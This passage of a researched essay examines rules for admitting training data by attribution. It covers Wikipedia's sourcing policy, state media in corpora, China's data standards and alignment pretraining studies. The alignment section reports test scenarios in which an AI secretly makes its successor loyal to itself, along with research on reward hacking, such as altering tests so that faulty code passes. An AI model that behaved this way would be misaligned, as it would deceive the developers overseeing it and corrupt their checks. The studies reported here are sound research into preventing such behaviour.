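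Another experiment found that simply deleting harmful text could backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They then gave the models safety training and some harmless extra training on mathematics, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate was 38.8 percent with ordinary web text and 43.8 percent with only the safest text. It fell to 33.6 percent when they added harmful pages rewritten with context, such as a page about lynching postcards turned into a parent's explanation to a child. Adding examples of refusals brought it to 25.1 percent, and adding moral lessons brought it to 20.0 percent.

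A strict rule that every text have a named person behind it would also exclude those additions, because language models wrote them. A rule that accepted institutions could admit them if the developer took responsibility for them. A developer that wanted only signed text would have to pay people to write such material or make an exception for its own additions.

### Text about AI

Novels, films and research papers often describe AI systems deceiving or overpowering humans. Some researchers worry that a model which learns to predict such stories will act them out when someone addresses it as an AI. This is a concern for alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

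In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They varied only the text about AI, then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the AI has to design its own successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's values instead of the developer's.

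The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, which discarded 9 percent of the pretraining data, lowered this to 31 percent. Adding invented documents in which AIs behave well lowered it to 9 percent, though they made up only about 1 percent of the text. Adding documents in which AIs behave badly raised it to 51 percent.

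The invented documents described situations similar to those in the test, so some improvement is unsurprising. But on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, the examples of good behavior cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, while the examples of bad behavior made no difference. Choosing between two written options also differs greatly from acting over hours with real tools, and the team had the resources for only one training run of each kind.

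An attribution rule would do little to improve a model's values. Much of the gloomiest writing about AI is signed, from science fiction to safety research, so the rule would keep it. A rule requiring a named person as author would exclude the nearly 15 million invented documents, which came from language models, along with Maini and colleagues' rewritten pages. Adding good examples is what helped in both experiments, and knowing who wrote the rest of the corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

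### What later training can change

Fine-tuning, or post-training, uses example conversations and preferences between answers. It can greatly change a model's manner, probably largely by teaching the model which of its many voices to use. In Tice and colleagues' tests, the effects of pretraining persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one pretrained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model pretrained with bad examples also did better than the one with ordinary text, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct a habit the model has learned distinctly, as with 4chan.

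Post-training can also hide a problem without removing it. After safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request. The extra mathematics training then made such requests succeed almost four times as often against the model with ordinary pretraining, but barely changed their success rate against the one with safer pretraining.

A developer can add missing text without starting again. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents in the last 1 percent of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that, in ordinary use, models were safest when rewritten text and refusal text were added in the middle of pretraining. By analogy, if someone had kept the excluded testimony, a developer could restore some of it late in training.

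Studies disagree about whether such late additions last. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) summarises studies in which they survived later trial-and-error training, and another in which they mostly disappeared when the model learned to reason at length. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) added documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means gaming the measure that training rewards, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Models that learn to do it can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, and the hope was that models that saw it as acceptable would not. The models came to describe reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which similar documents eliminated the problem, so the result may depend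 on details of the training.

Jose and Stastny found that added documents steered later behaviour more predictably when they introduced a new association than when they had to override an old one. If that holds for testimony, it would be easier to add a missing group's voice than to correct a hostile picture of that group that the model had already learned from thousands of signed pages. Post-training may not restore political balance by itself. In the post-training data that Ceron and colleagues studied, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 4.5 or 6.3 to one, a stronger skew than in any of the pretraining corpora.

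### Being disbelieved, and lacking the words

The philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* names two wrongs that are relevant to which people a model understands. Testimonial injustice happens when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose true account an all-white jury refuses to believe. Hermeneutical injustice happens when people cannot make sense of their own experience, or explain it to others, because their group has had too little part in shaping the shared vocabulary.

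Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits an attribution rule badly because it requires prejudice, and she doesn't count an honest misjudgement of somebody's credibility. The rule excludes an unsigned post whoever wrote it, and a developer might adopt it out of worry about forgeries rather than prejudice against the writers. It can still burden some people much more than others, because those who risk losing a job or a home have more reason not to sign. Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks in the first place, and a developer who knew whom the rule silenced and didn't care would come close to treating people that way.

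A model trained mostly on employers' and officials' accounts might treat a worker's complaint as improbable. Researchers could test this by giving it the same complaint several times, changing only the speaker's apparent race, sex or job. Equal doubt towards every speaker would be a sign of ignorance, but if the model doubted some more than others, it would be reproducing the pattern Fricker describes, although a program may not hold prejudices in the way a juror does. Feng and colleagues found that the choice of training text can change how well a model recognises hate speech against different groups, by a point or two, but they didn't test whether it believes people.

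Lacking the words for an experience is the more serious worry. One of Fricker's examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s after a professor's repeated unwanted advances. She had no accepted term for what had happened, so when she applied for unemployment benefit she gave "personal reasons" and was refused. Women who compared their experiences then settled on the term "sexual harassment".

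Many such comparisons now take place on forums, under usernames. If the training data excluded those forums, terms that catch on would still enter it later, because journalists and lawyers soon adopt them. But the data could lose the many individual accounts that show which situations people apply those terms to, and it would never include terms that don't reach a newspaper.

The people on the forum would still have their word, so the gap would be in the model's understanding rather than in society's, as it was in Wood's case. It would hurt them when they had to rely on the model, for instance if a benefits office used it to sort claims and it filed an unfamiliar complaint under "personal reasons". The model could also miss abuse. People invent coded insults on anonymous boards to evade moderators, and a model that has never read those boards may not recognize the insult when a victim quotes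 one.

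## What has Wikipedia's rule on published sources left out?

For about two decades, Wikipedia's volunteers have enforced a rule that they may add only what a reliable source has already published, though they may write anonymously. The rule has kept out most oral knowledge and reproduced gaps in what publishers print about poorer countries. It explains less of the missing coverage of women, because volunteers have closed part of that gap without changing the rule.

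### The rule

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that nobody has made the material up. An editor who is certain of a fact still needs a published source for it, and an earlier version of the policy put the standard as "verifiability, not truth". Three related rules fill this in:

- No original research: editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.
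- Reliable sources: editors should use publications with a reputation for checking facts, such as academic journals, university textbooks and reputable newspapers. Forum posts, personal blogs and self-published books mostly don't count, unless the writer is an expert whom independent publishers have already printed.
- Notability: a subject gets an article only if reliable, independent sources on it exist.

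The policy bans self-published text on the grounds that if a fact belongs in the encyclopedia, "someone else will probably have published it in independent, reliable sources." Anyone who wants to train a model only on attributable text is making much the same assumption.

Of the five rules for training data, the institution rule is the closest to Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's editors can cite an unsigned ministry report but usually not a plumber's signed blog. They may not cite Wikipedia itself, because anyone can edit it. A named-person rule would also exclude Wikipedia, since most of its editors use pseudonyms, even though they summarise books and articles that the rule might well admit.

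### Biographies of women

On 20 June 2026, 20.38 percent of the 2.1 million biographies on English Wikipedia were about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer group that writes missing articles about women. The share was 15.5 percent in October 2014. Women account for about 27 percent of the biographies added since 2015, so the overall share can't pass 27 percent unless that rate rises.

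Much of the gap among younger people comes from sport. In 2023, Andrew Gray, a Wikipedia editor, counted biographies of living people with and without athletes.

| Decade of birth | Women, all biographies | Women, without athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| 1970s | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| 1990s | 24.5% | 50.5% |

About 85 percent of the people born in the 1990s who have Wikipedia biographies are athletes, and only a fifth of those athletes are women. Newspapers print far more about men's sport, so this part of the gender gap probably comes from the published sources. For people born in the 1950s, removing athletes makes little difference to the gap.

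Editors' choices also affect what Wikipedia leaves out. In *Survival of the Notable*, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) followed biographies through Wikipedia's deletion process from 2001 to 2023 and found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion faster than men's. Editors also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. In earlier work that Huq and Ciampaglia describe, Francesca Tripodi examined 22,174 biographies nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Women's biographies were more likely to be nominated but also more likely to survive. If editors had only been applying the rule, mistaken nominations should have been about equally common for both sexes. Another earlier study found no systematic bias in the final decisions on articles of interest to men or women, so the problem may lie mainly in which articles editors challenge.

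The best evidence that the rule alone doesn't determine who gets a biography comes from American biology departments. David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar looked up 5,825 professors at leading research universities. In 2024, 9.36 percent of the women and 7.47 percent of the men had a biography on English Wikipedia (Dolan 2026, *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*). Men had been ahead until 2018. Editors connected with Women in Red had written 78 of the 163 women's biographies created since 2015 (Bayer and Czarking0 2026, *Women in blue?*). The study covers only people still employed in 2024, so its figures for earlier years are rough. Still, the volunteers evidently found enough published material once they looked for it.

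Coverage in published sources also doesn't necessarily reflect merit. Bayer and Czarking0 describe a survey of 1,839 professors in Germany in which the number of articles a professor had published did not predict whether they had a biography on German Wikipedia. Press coverage and social media activity each helped slightly.

### Donna Strickland's draft

On 2 October 2018 Donna Strickland, a Canadian physicist, won a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on intense laser pulses. *How We Can All Fix Wikipedia's Lack of Female Representation* (Pressman, 2018) notes that she was the first woman to win it in 55 years and only the third ever. She had no Wikipedia article at the time. A new user had submitted a draft in March, but a volunteer reviewer had declined it on 23 May.

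In *Strickland incident*, the reviewer, under his username Bradv (2018), writes that he thought Strickland might qualify, but that the draft cited only three sources: a 1985 paper she had co-written, a biography from The Optical Society, of which she had been president, and a profile from her university. None was independent of her. Several senior administrators told him he was wrong, because the guideline for academics accepts fellows of major scholarly societies and, in their reading, doesn't require independent sources.

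Even on the reviewer's own reading, declining the draft did not mean that Strickland failed the notability test. Notability depends on whether sources exist, and he had judged only the ones in the draft. He regrets not spending a few more minutes looking for others. But about 4,000 drafts were waiting for review, the new user never came back, and nobody else touched the draft for four months. Somebody published an article within 90 minutes of the prize.

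The case is weaker evidence of bias against women than the headlines suggested. The Signpost (2018), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, cites a count in which 12 of the 91 scientists who had won Nobel Prizes since 2007 had no article before they won. George Smith, who shared the 2018 chemistry prize, also had no article. Katherine Maher, then head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, told journalists that the site was "a mirror of the world's biases, not the source of them", a description that fits the athletes better than the biologists.

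A training set limited to attributable text would probably have covered Strickland. A named-person rule would admit her 1985 paper, and an institution rule would admit all three sources that Bradv turned down. Wikipedia also requires sources to be independent of their subject, which neither of those rules does, so its gaps in biography will overstate what they would exclude. Wikipedia is a closer parallel when records are missing. A program that filters billions of pages would judge each one by the information attached to it, as an overworked reviewer would, and would reject pages whose authors a short search could have identified.

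### Poorer countries

In 2005 British publishers produced one book for every 372 people, according to *People are Knowledge*, the Centre for Internet & Society's account of an experiment in citing speech. The figure was one for every 7,869 people in South Africa and one for roughly every 11,000 in India. An editor writing about a village in Kerala therefore has far less to cite than one writing about a village in Kent. The Centre, an Indian research organisation, adds that Indian and South African libraries often have no electronic index and can be hard to enter, so some published sources are effectively unavailable to editors.

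Wikipedia's content also depends on who edits it. Baker and Al Sawadi (2026), in *Wikipedia as a sociotechnical phenomenon*, examined 800 pairings of an article with one of its most active editors. In 67.9 percent, the editor was in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand or Japan. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) notes that much of what Wikipedia contains about poorer countries comes from writers in richer ones. A count of articles per country would not show this, because an article about Kenya counts the same whether a Kenyan or a foreigner wrote it.

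These figures don't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of unequal free time and internet access. But the shortage of books would remain even if every editor lived in Kerala, and an AI developer who accepted only published text would face the same shortage.

### The oral citations project

In 2011 the Wikimedia Foundation funded an attempt to work around the shortage of published sources. Achal Prabhala, a member of its advisory board, worked with Wikipedia editors in Hindi, Malayalam and Northern Sotho. They interviewed people in person in Ga-Sebotlane, a village in Limpopo, South Africa, and by telephone in Kannur, in northern Kerala. They put the recordings and transcripts on Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's media library, then wrote articles that cited them as sources. Chokkapan (2012), in *Wiki goes the oral citation way*, mentions the Limpopo women who are experts in brewing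 beer from marula fruit.

One article described surr, a children's game from northern India. Two teams of four play on a rectangle divided into quarters, and one team tries to get through all the quarters without being touched. Children from poor farming families used to play it on empty fields. The article's sources were interviews with two Indian public servants who remembered the game.

Ford's *Ethnographies of the Digitally Dispossessed* describes the debate that followed. On a noticeboard for disputes about sources, one editor dismissed an interviewee as "simply a layperson". Another pointed out that Prabhala, who had uploaded the recordings, was not a professional ethnographer. On a mailing list, the historian and veteran Wikipedia editor Ziko van Dijk argued that witnesses are unreliable, that one person's memory may not hold for other villages, and that somebody with training has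 to compare several accounts. Ting Chen, a former chair of the Foundation's board, replied that scholars can't pay attention to everything.

Van Dijk's objection is strong for claims about how old surr is or how widely children played it, because two people's memories are poor evidence of either. It is weak for the rules, since it is hard to think of better witnesses than people who played the game, and an anthropologist would have had to ask the same sort of people. The project had also proposed collecting accounts from several speakers with different views, which partly answers the objection, though the surr article relied on only two.

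The mailing list discussion ended within a week without agreement. Opponents added warning labels to the article, deleted text and removed the links to the recordings. The article was still there ten years later, but it was short, and its only linked citation was a newspaper story about surr. The facts got into Wikipedia by being republished, but the people who knew the game disappeared from the sources, much as the Shropshire woman disappeared from the history of foxglove.

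Wikipedia's strictness also had the side effect of letting in oral knowledge without a source. The Centre for Internet & Society found that many articles on local subjects in the Hindi, Malayalam and Northern Sotho editions had no citations. Their editors were apparently writing down what people around them knew, and nobody who objected could read the language. The proposal would have attached a speaker and a recording to that knowledge.

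The idea of oral citations has survived without becoming general policy. *Indigenous Knowledge for Wikipedia*, a 2016 set of slides by Gallert, Winschiers-Theophilus and colleagues, who worked with OvaHerero people in Namibia, states that English Wikipedia did not allow them. The Wikimedia movement later adopted "knowledge equity" as a goal for 2030. According to Wikispore's *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, this goal requires including oral and traditional knowledge.

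The newest attempt supplies some of the checking that van Dijk wanted. OpenSpeaks Archives (2026), which records languages with few written sources, published a framework in March that combines a record of origin, review by other community members, and subtitles in several languages. In one recording, Manjula Bhuyan, a farmer who speaks Juray (a language with about 25,000 speakers), describes her difficulties with India's biometric identity system. OpenSpeaks Archives considers the recording ready for citation, and some of its other videos already appear in Wikipedia articles. It also plans to deposit its material in a public archive in Germany. That might help, because Wikipedia's policy counts documents in public archives as published, but editors could still dispute whether a speaker is reliable.

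### Accuracy, hoaxes and discouraged sources

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* gave experts 42 pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without telling them which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. *Britannica* rejected the method, and *Nature* stood by it. The test is good evidence that anonymous volunteers can write a decent science article, but weaker evidence for the sourcing rule, because articles then had far fewer citations than they do now.

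The same year, a false biography linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations exposed a weakness by staying on the site for about four months. Wikipedia then adopted much stricter rules on living people, which Bradv gives as one reason for his caution over Strickland. In 2016 Srijan Kumar, Robert West and Jure Leskovec published a study of more than 20,000 articles that editors had marked as hoaxes. Editors caught most of them quickly, but about one in a hundred lasted for over a year. One useful clue to a hoax was the record of the account that created the article. An account can build this record without revealing anybody's name, which is a point in favour of the account rule.

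The information in a published source can also come from an anonymous one. In 2008 an American student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the nickname, and the article later cited one of them as evidence. The policy forbids using publications that rely on Wikipedia, but an editor can't always tell which ones do. A model could learn the nickname from those newspapers, just as it could learn the name Mother Hutton from signed books.

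Editors also keep a list of sources they have argued about repeatedly, with a verdict on each, from generally reliable to "deprecated". They deprecated the British newspaper the *Daily Mail* in 2017, and the software now warns anyone who tries to cite it. Editors can still cite a discouraged source as evidence about itself. The main policy makes finer distinctions than a list of outlets can. It accepts reputable newspapers in general but not for medical claims, whereas a filter that admitted a newspaper to a corpus would normally admit its health stories too. The list doesn't show how many errors it prevents.

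### A reader can go elsewhere

A model trained on published sources would inherit the same shortage of books from India and South Africa and the same surplus of male athletes. Some of this imbalance already reaches models through Wikipedia. Huq and Ciampaglia warn that models trained on Wikipedia may pick up its bias against women.

Wikipedia's accuracy is less likely to carry over to a model trained only on attributable sources. Wikipedia's editors compare individual sentences with their sources and can delete any that disagree. Under an admissibility rule, developers would check only where a document came from, then train the model on everything in it.

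Editors can also argue about an exception. They reversed the decision on Strickland in an afternoon, and they could accept Bhuyan's recording while rejecting a worse one. Baker and Al Sawadi found that small groups of editors sometimes dominate the arguments over controversial articles. But a developer who filters billions of documents can't argue about each one, only about whole sites or types of source.

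The largest difference between Wikipedia and a chatbot is what people want from them. Wikipedia leaves out instruction manuals on purpose, so it loses little by refusing forum posts about dishwashers, and readers who need those posts can search the rest of the web. People ask a chatbot to diagnose a broken dishwasher, so leaving the posts out of its training data matters much more.

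## Would strict rules entrench the views of established institutions?

Developers can't argue over individual documents as Wikipedia's editors do, so a strict rule about sources might give governments, companies and large publishers a lasting advantage, even on subjects where they are wrong. The argument for this kind of entrenchment has four premises:

1. Institutions can produce attributable text more cheaply than other people can.
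2. A strict rule therefore raises their share of the training text.
3. Models pick up the opinions in their training text.
4. People rely on models, so those opinions spread.

The second premise is true of some rules but not others. The third has good experimental support, though most of the evidence concerns one country's state media. The fourth is plausible, but the studies discussed here don't test it.

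### Who would gain a larger share

Institutions can almost certainly meet attribution rules more easily than individuals can. A ministry already pays people to write and can easily add its name, while a nurse who signs a complaint may lose her job. State media also publish in many languages and don't charge readers. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million articles by such outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual companion. Serbia, with 6.6 million people, accounts for 991,000 of the non-English pages.

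Whether a rule raises an institution's share depends on what else the rule removes. The ranges below are rough estimates based on the earlier guesses about which web pages carry a name. One end of each range assumes that all the low guesses are right, and the other that all the high guesses are, so a mix of low and high guesses could give a result outside the range.

| Kind of page | Percent of web text now | Under a named-person rule | Under a rule accepting people or institutions |
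|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0 | 20–32 | 12–19 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 0–3 | 15–17 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 21–34 | 8–19 |
| Comments, reviews and question-and-answer forums | 11.0 | 0–1 | 0–1 |

A rule requiring a named person would at least double journalism's share, but bloggers would probably keep theirs, and companies would lose most of their product pages. A rule that accepted institutions would help companies that sell things. Neither rule would help governments much in English, where state media make up only about 0.2 percent of recent pages.

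In small languages the premise is much stronger. Suppose a rule keeps all of the state media's pages and a fraction *a* of everything else. A share *s* then becomes

*s* / (*s* + *a*(1 − *s*))

State media supply 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian ones. If the rule kept all of those pages and half of the others, the shares would rise to about 30 and 14 percent. State media also supply 6.8 percent of Māori pages and 6.4 percent of Scottish Gaelic ones, but these all come from broadcasters that Li and colleagues class as editorially independent. A larger share for these broadcasters is less worrying, and without their pages a model would know the two languages less well.

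### Newspapers refuse and governments don't

Rules based on consent can reduce the amount of institutional text in training data. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 that spread misinformation, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news sites for accuracy. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had been 23 percent in September 2023.

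Common Crawl's crawler is the most relevant one for training data. By May 2025, about 48 percent of the reputable sites barred it, compared with 3 percent of the misinformation sites. A developer who respected these sites' robots.txt files would therefore lose a lot of signed, edited journalism and hardly any misinformation.

The robots.txt files make the misinformation sites look more open than they are, though. Some sites block crawlers without using robots.txt, by refusing to send pages to any crawler that gives a certain name. When the researchers used the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8 percent of reputable sites and 25.6 percent of misinformation sites appeared to block them. The researchers also didn't check which sites ended up in any training corpus.

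Li and colleagues examined a corpus and found that refusals to be crawled affect some institutions far more than others. They sorted state media into outlets whose editors are independent, such as the BBC, and outlets that a government controls, such as Russia's RT. In English crawls, controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. They attribute a jump in 2016 to more content from controlled outlets, and the steep final rise to independent outlets opting out of crawling.

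The 93 percent sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole shrank from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the figures, controlled outlets went from roughly 0.14 to 0.18 percent of all pages, and independent ones from 0.22 to 0.01 percent. What changed most is that the independent broadcasters left. (The team applied 2025 ratings to every year. With 2022 ratings the rise is from 33 to 82 percent.)

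A rule that admitted only institutional sources, and also respected publishers' refusals, would favour the institutions that want machines to read them, which are not usually the ones with the best editors. Rich developers can license some of the newspapers that refused, while poor developers have to rely on institutions that publish for free.

### Six studies of state media

The best evidence for the third premise is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six studies, five of them about China.

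The researchers first compared the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus drawn from web crawls, with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: articles that the authorities scripted, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the studies' website, describes how they broke every document into overlapping runs of five words and counted a match when the cosine similarity of two documents' runs reached 0.2. Two documents with 100 different runs each would reach that level if they shared 20.

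About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent. The Chinese Wikipedia site supplies only about 0.04 percent, so a share roughly 41 times as large is less alarming than it sounds. The rates for particular subjects are more worrying. Among documents that mention the Party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee, up to 24 percent matched.

The team could test commercial models only indirectly, by giving each one the first half of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed the phrases correctly 3 to 10 percent of the time, at least as often as they did for general Chinese web text. The phrases were very probably in their training data, though perhaps as quotations in other sources.

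The third study was an experiment in which Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on scripted articles, other state-controlled news or ordinary CulturaX text. They then asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The model called China an autocratic country before the extra training and answered that "China is a democratic country" afterwards, as the researchers recount in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

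Some of that 80 percent has nothing to do with scripting. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, another page on the website, all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Ordinary CulturaX text is also an imperfect control, because at the average match rate about 105 of 6,400 documents would resemble state-coordinated media. The researchers also warn that recently read text influences a model more, so the same articles scattered through a full pretraining run would presumably have less effect.

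In the next two studies, Waight and colleagues put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. According to their companion site, nine annotators who didn't know which answer was which rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75.3 percent of comparisons. The pattern also held for questions that real users had typed.

The last study, *Cross-National Audit*, compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its main language. Four models each answered about 135 politically sensitive questions per country, once in English and once in the local language, and another model judged which answer was more favourable to the leader or institution. The local-language answers were more favourable in countries with a less free press. In countries with a very free press, there was little difference, and the English answers were occasionally more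 favourable.

Messing, a co-author, has since repeated the audits on 2026 models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse correlation.

### Cause and correlation

Only the Llama experiment shows cause and effect, because it compares a model with itself before and after known additions to its training data. It shows that state-coordinated text can shift a model's answers. The completed phrases make it likely that such text is also why ChatGPT answers differently in Chinese, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

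The comparison of countries is correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with little press freedom differ in other ways that could matter. For instance, their languages may have less text online or more deferential customs for writing about officials. The correlation also appeared in newer models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of old ones, but this doesn't show what causes it.

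Even if media control is the cause, it can work in two ways, because a government both adds favourable text and stops people from publishing criticism. The Llama experiment tests only the effect of added text. An attribution rule could strengthen both effects, because it admits the official newspaper and removes unsigned criticism that got past the censor. If a rule kept all the matching documents about Party plenums and half of the others, the matching share would rise from 24 to 39 percent. I find this the hardest part of the entrenchment argument to answer. It applies much more to an institution rule than to a named-person rule, which would drop any official text without a byline.

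Models from Chinese companies are weaker evidence about training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, so a flattering answer may come from a deliberate restriction. Those regulations don't explain why an American model describes the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English.

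None of the six studies measured whether anyone changed their mind after reading an answer. Waight and colleagues rely on other research for evidence that models are persuasive. They do suggest why a chatbot could be more persuasive than a state newspaper, whose readers can at least see whose it is. A model "severs information and opinion from their source", they write in a passage quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*.

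### Institutions disagree with each other

Institutions often disagree, but the argument so far assumes that they share one view. For example, Russian state media write that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media write that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". A rule that admits institutional sources would admit both statements.

A strict rule would admit far more English articles from Russian government-controlled outlets than from Ukrainian ones. The collection used by Li and colleagues has 215,984 of the former and 4,066 of the latter, a ratio of 53 to 1. The rule would therefore favour the government that publishes more in English, regardless of which has the better case.

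Giving the governments equal space might not help much either, because their accounts of their own dispute may be a poor substitute for a third party's. Li and colleagues asked four models who owns each of 251 disputed territories, and let them look up state media first. Reading articles from all the claimants made the models' answers more consistent across languages than reading only one country's articles. But it also gave the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of fact. The result is only suggestive, because the models were from 2024 and looked the text up rather than training on it.

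### Copies that have lost their origin

If the 3.1 million matching documents were all on official websites, a developer could find them by web address and decide how much weight to give them. But if other sites had copied them without credit, the web address would point to the wrong source, and a label naming the original one would be much more useful.

There seems to be no published count, but two figures suggest a good deal of copying. Li and colleagues searched by address and found that state outlets supply only about 0.2 percent of Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues searched by wording and found 1.64 percent. The studies used different corpora and different definitions of state media, so it would be wrong to conclude that seven eighths of the text had lost its origin. Government and court websites could also account for a lot of it, since they supply 1.65 percent of the Chinese documents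 in CulturaX. (That figure is almost the same as the match rate, but it counts every page on those sites, whatever it is about.)

A copy on a ministry's site still has an accountable institution behind it. A copy on a commercial news portal also passes an institution rule, but it appears under the portal's name, which hides its origin, much as the Pravda network's copies hide theirs. The search by wording avoids this problem, and a developer could use it to label such passages throughout a corpus.

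It would still miss looser borrowing. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* estimates how often one outlet repeats a quotation because another has used it. On average, Russian state-controlled media caused 24.2 percent of such repetitions at other Russian outlets. The radio station Echo of Moscow, which the study treats as independent, caused 24.7 percent. The station's own journalists may have written every word around those quotations, so a correct byline would not show the influence.

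### China's rule in practice

China already has an admissibility rule for training data. The binding part, Article 7 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires providers to use data from "lawful sources". Two national standards from the State Administration for Market Regulation, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) and *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), supply the detail. Both took effect on 1 November 2025 and are formally recommendations, but the second is meant to support the registration of AI services with the authorities.

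Their main requirements on sources are these:

- The developer records where each item came from. For a web page this is the address. For a supplied dataset it is the dataset's name and the organisation behind it, with a contract or licence.
- The developer doesn't collect anything whose owner has forbidden collection, for example through robots.txt.
- The developer checks a sample from each source. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the whole source is out.
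- Each language needs several sources, and a developer who uses foreign data must combine it with a reasonable amount of domestic data.

The record-keeping most closely resembles a rule that requires each source to have an address and a date. Anonymous forum posts can also meet that rule, so it would give little advantage to established institutions if it were the whole standard.

The 5 percent limit is different because a source can be an entire domain and the banned content covers 29 risks. Some of these would worry a developer anywhere, such as racial discrimination and breaches of privacy, but others include harming the "national image" and spreading "false and harmful information". If 6 percent of a forum's posts complained about officials in ways that a checker counted as harmful, the developer would have to drop the whole forum, even if every other post was about boilers. A Party newspaper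 is unlikely to exceed the limit on those grounds.

Another clause in the data standard seems meant to encourage variety but could have the opposite effect. Under it, each source should supply at least 1 percent of the data of its type, such as text in one language. Read literally, this allows at most 100 sources for all Chinese text and rules out any village website. The section on assessing compliance can also be read as applying the 1 percent to each kind of source, such as websites or users, which would be far milder. I would guess developers follow the milder reading.

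TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) barred training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity rules. The 2025 requirements on data sources, prepared by the same committee, don't repeat this ban. The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, write in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, their translation of a draft, that "safety" in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. They also think it unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the final requirements.

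The Chinese example therefore only partly supports the fear of entrenchment. The list of banned content and the habit of judging whole sites at once protect the official view, and a government could impose both without asking where any text came from. Records of origin make such orders easier to carry out, because a developer with an address for every document can delete everything from a site in minutes. The same records would let a developer elsewhere find state media and limit their share of the training data.

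### Two disputes with authority

In early 2020 Chinese authorities reported no clear evidence that the new coronavirus passed between people. According to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, they restricted medical staff from sharing contrary evidence, and international health organisations then amplified the official assurances. Doctors in Wuhan, including Ai Fen, had been warning one another since late December. On 20 January the government's expert, Zhong Nanshan, confirmed that the virus was spreading between people.

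If a model had been trained in the middle of that January only on institutional text, its training data would have shown several respected bodies in agreement, with no sign that they relied on the same source. A model trained a year later under the same rule would have got the medical facts right, because the institutions had corrected themselves. But it might still have lacked the doctors' account of how their superiors had silenced them.

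The institution was right about laetrile, a substance related to a compound in apricot kernels. Thousands of Americans with cancer took it in the 1970s. The US Food and Drug Administration maintained that there was no good evidence that it worked. Supporters accused the agency of protecting the drug industry, and more than twenty states legalised the treatment. The National Cancer Institute then sponsored a trial with 178 patients. The results, published in 1982, showed no benefit, and several patients had signs of cyanide poisoning.

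A rule requiring a named author would not have kept out the claims for laetrile, since its promoters signed their books. A rule requiring an institutional source would have kept out some of them, but it would still have let in statements from the twenty state legislatures that legalized laetrile.

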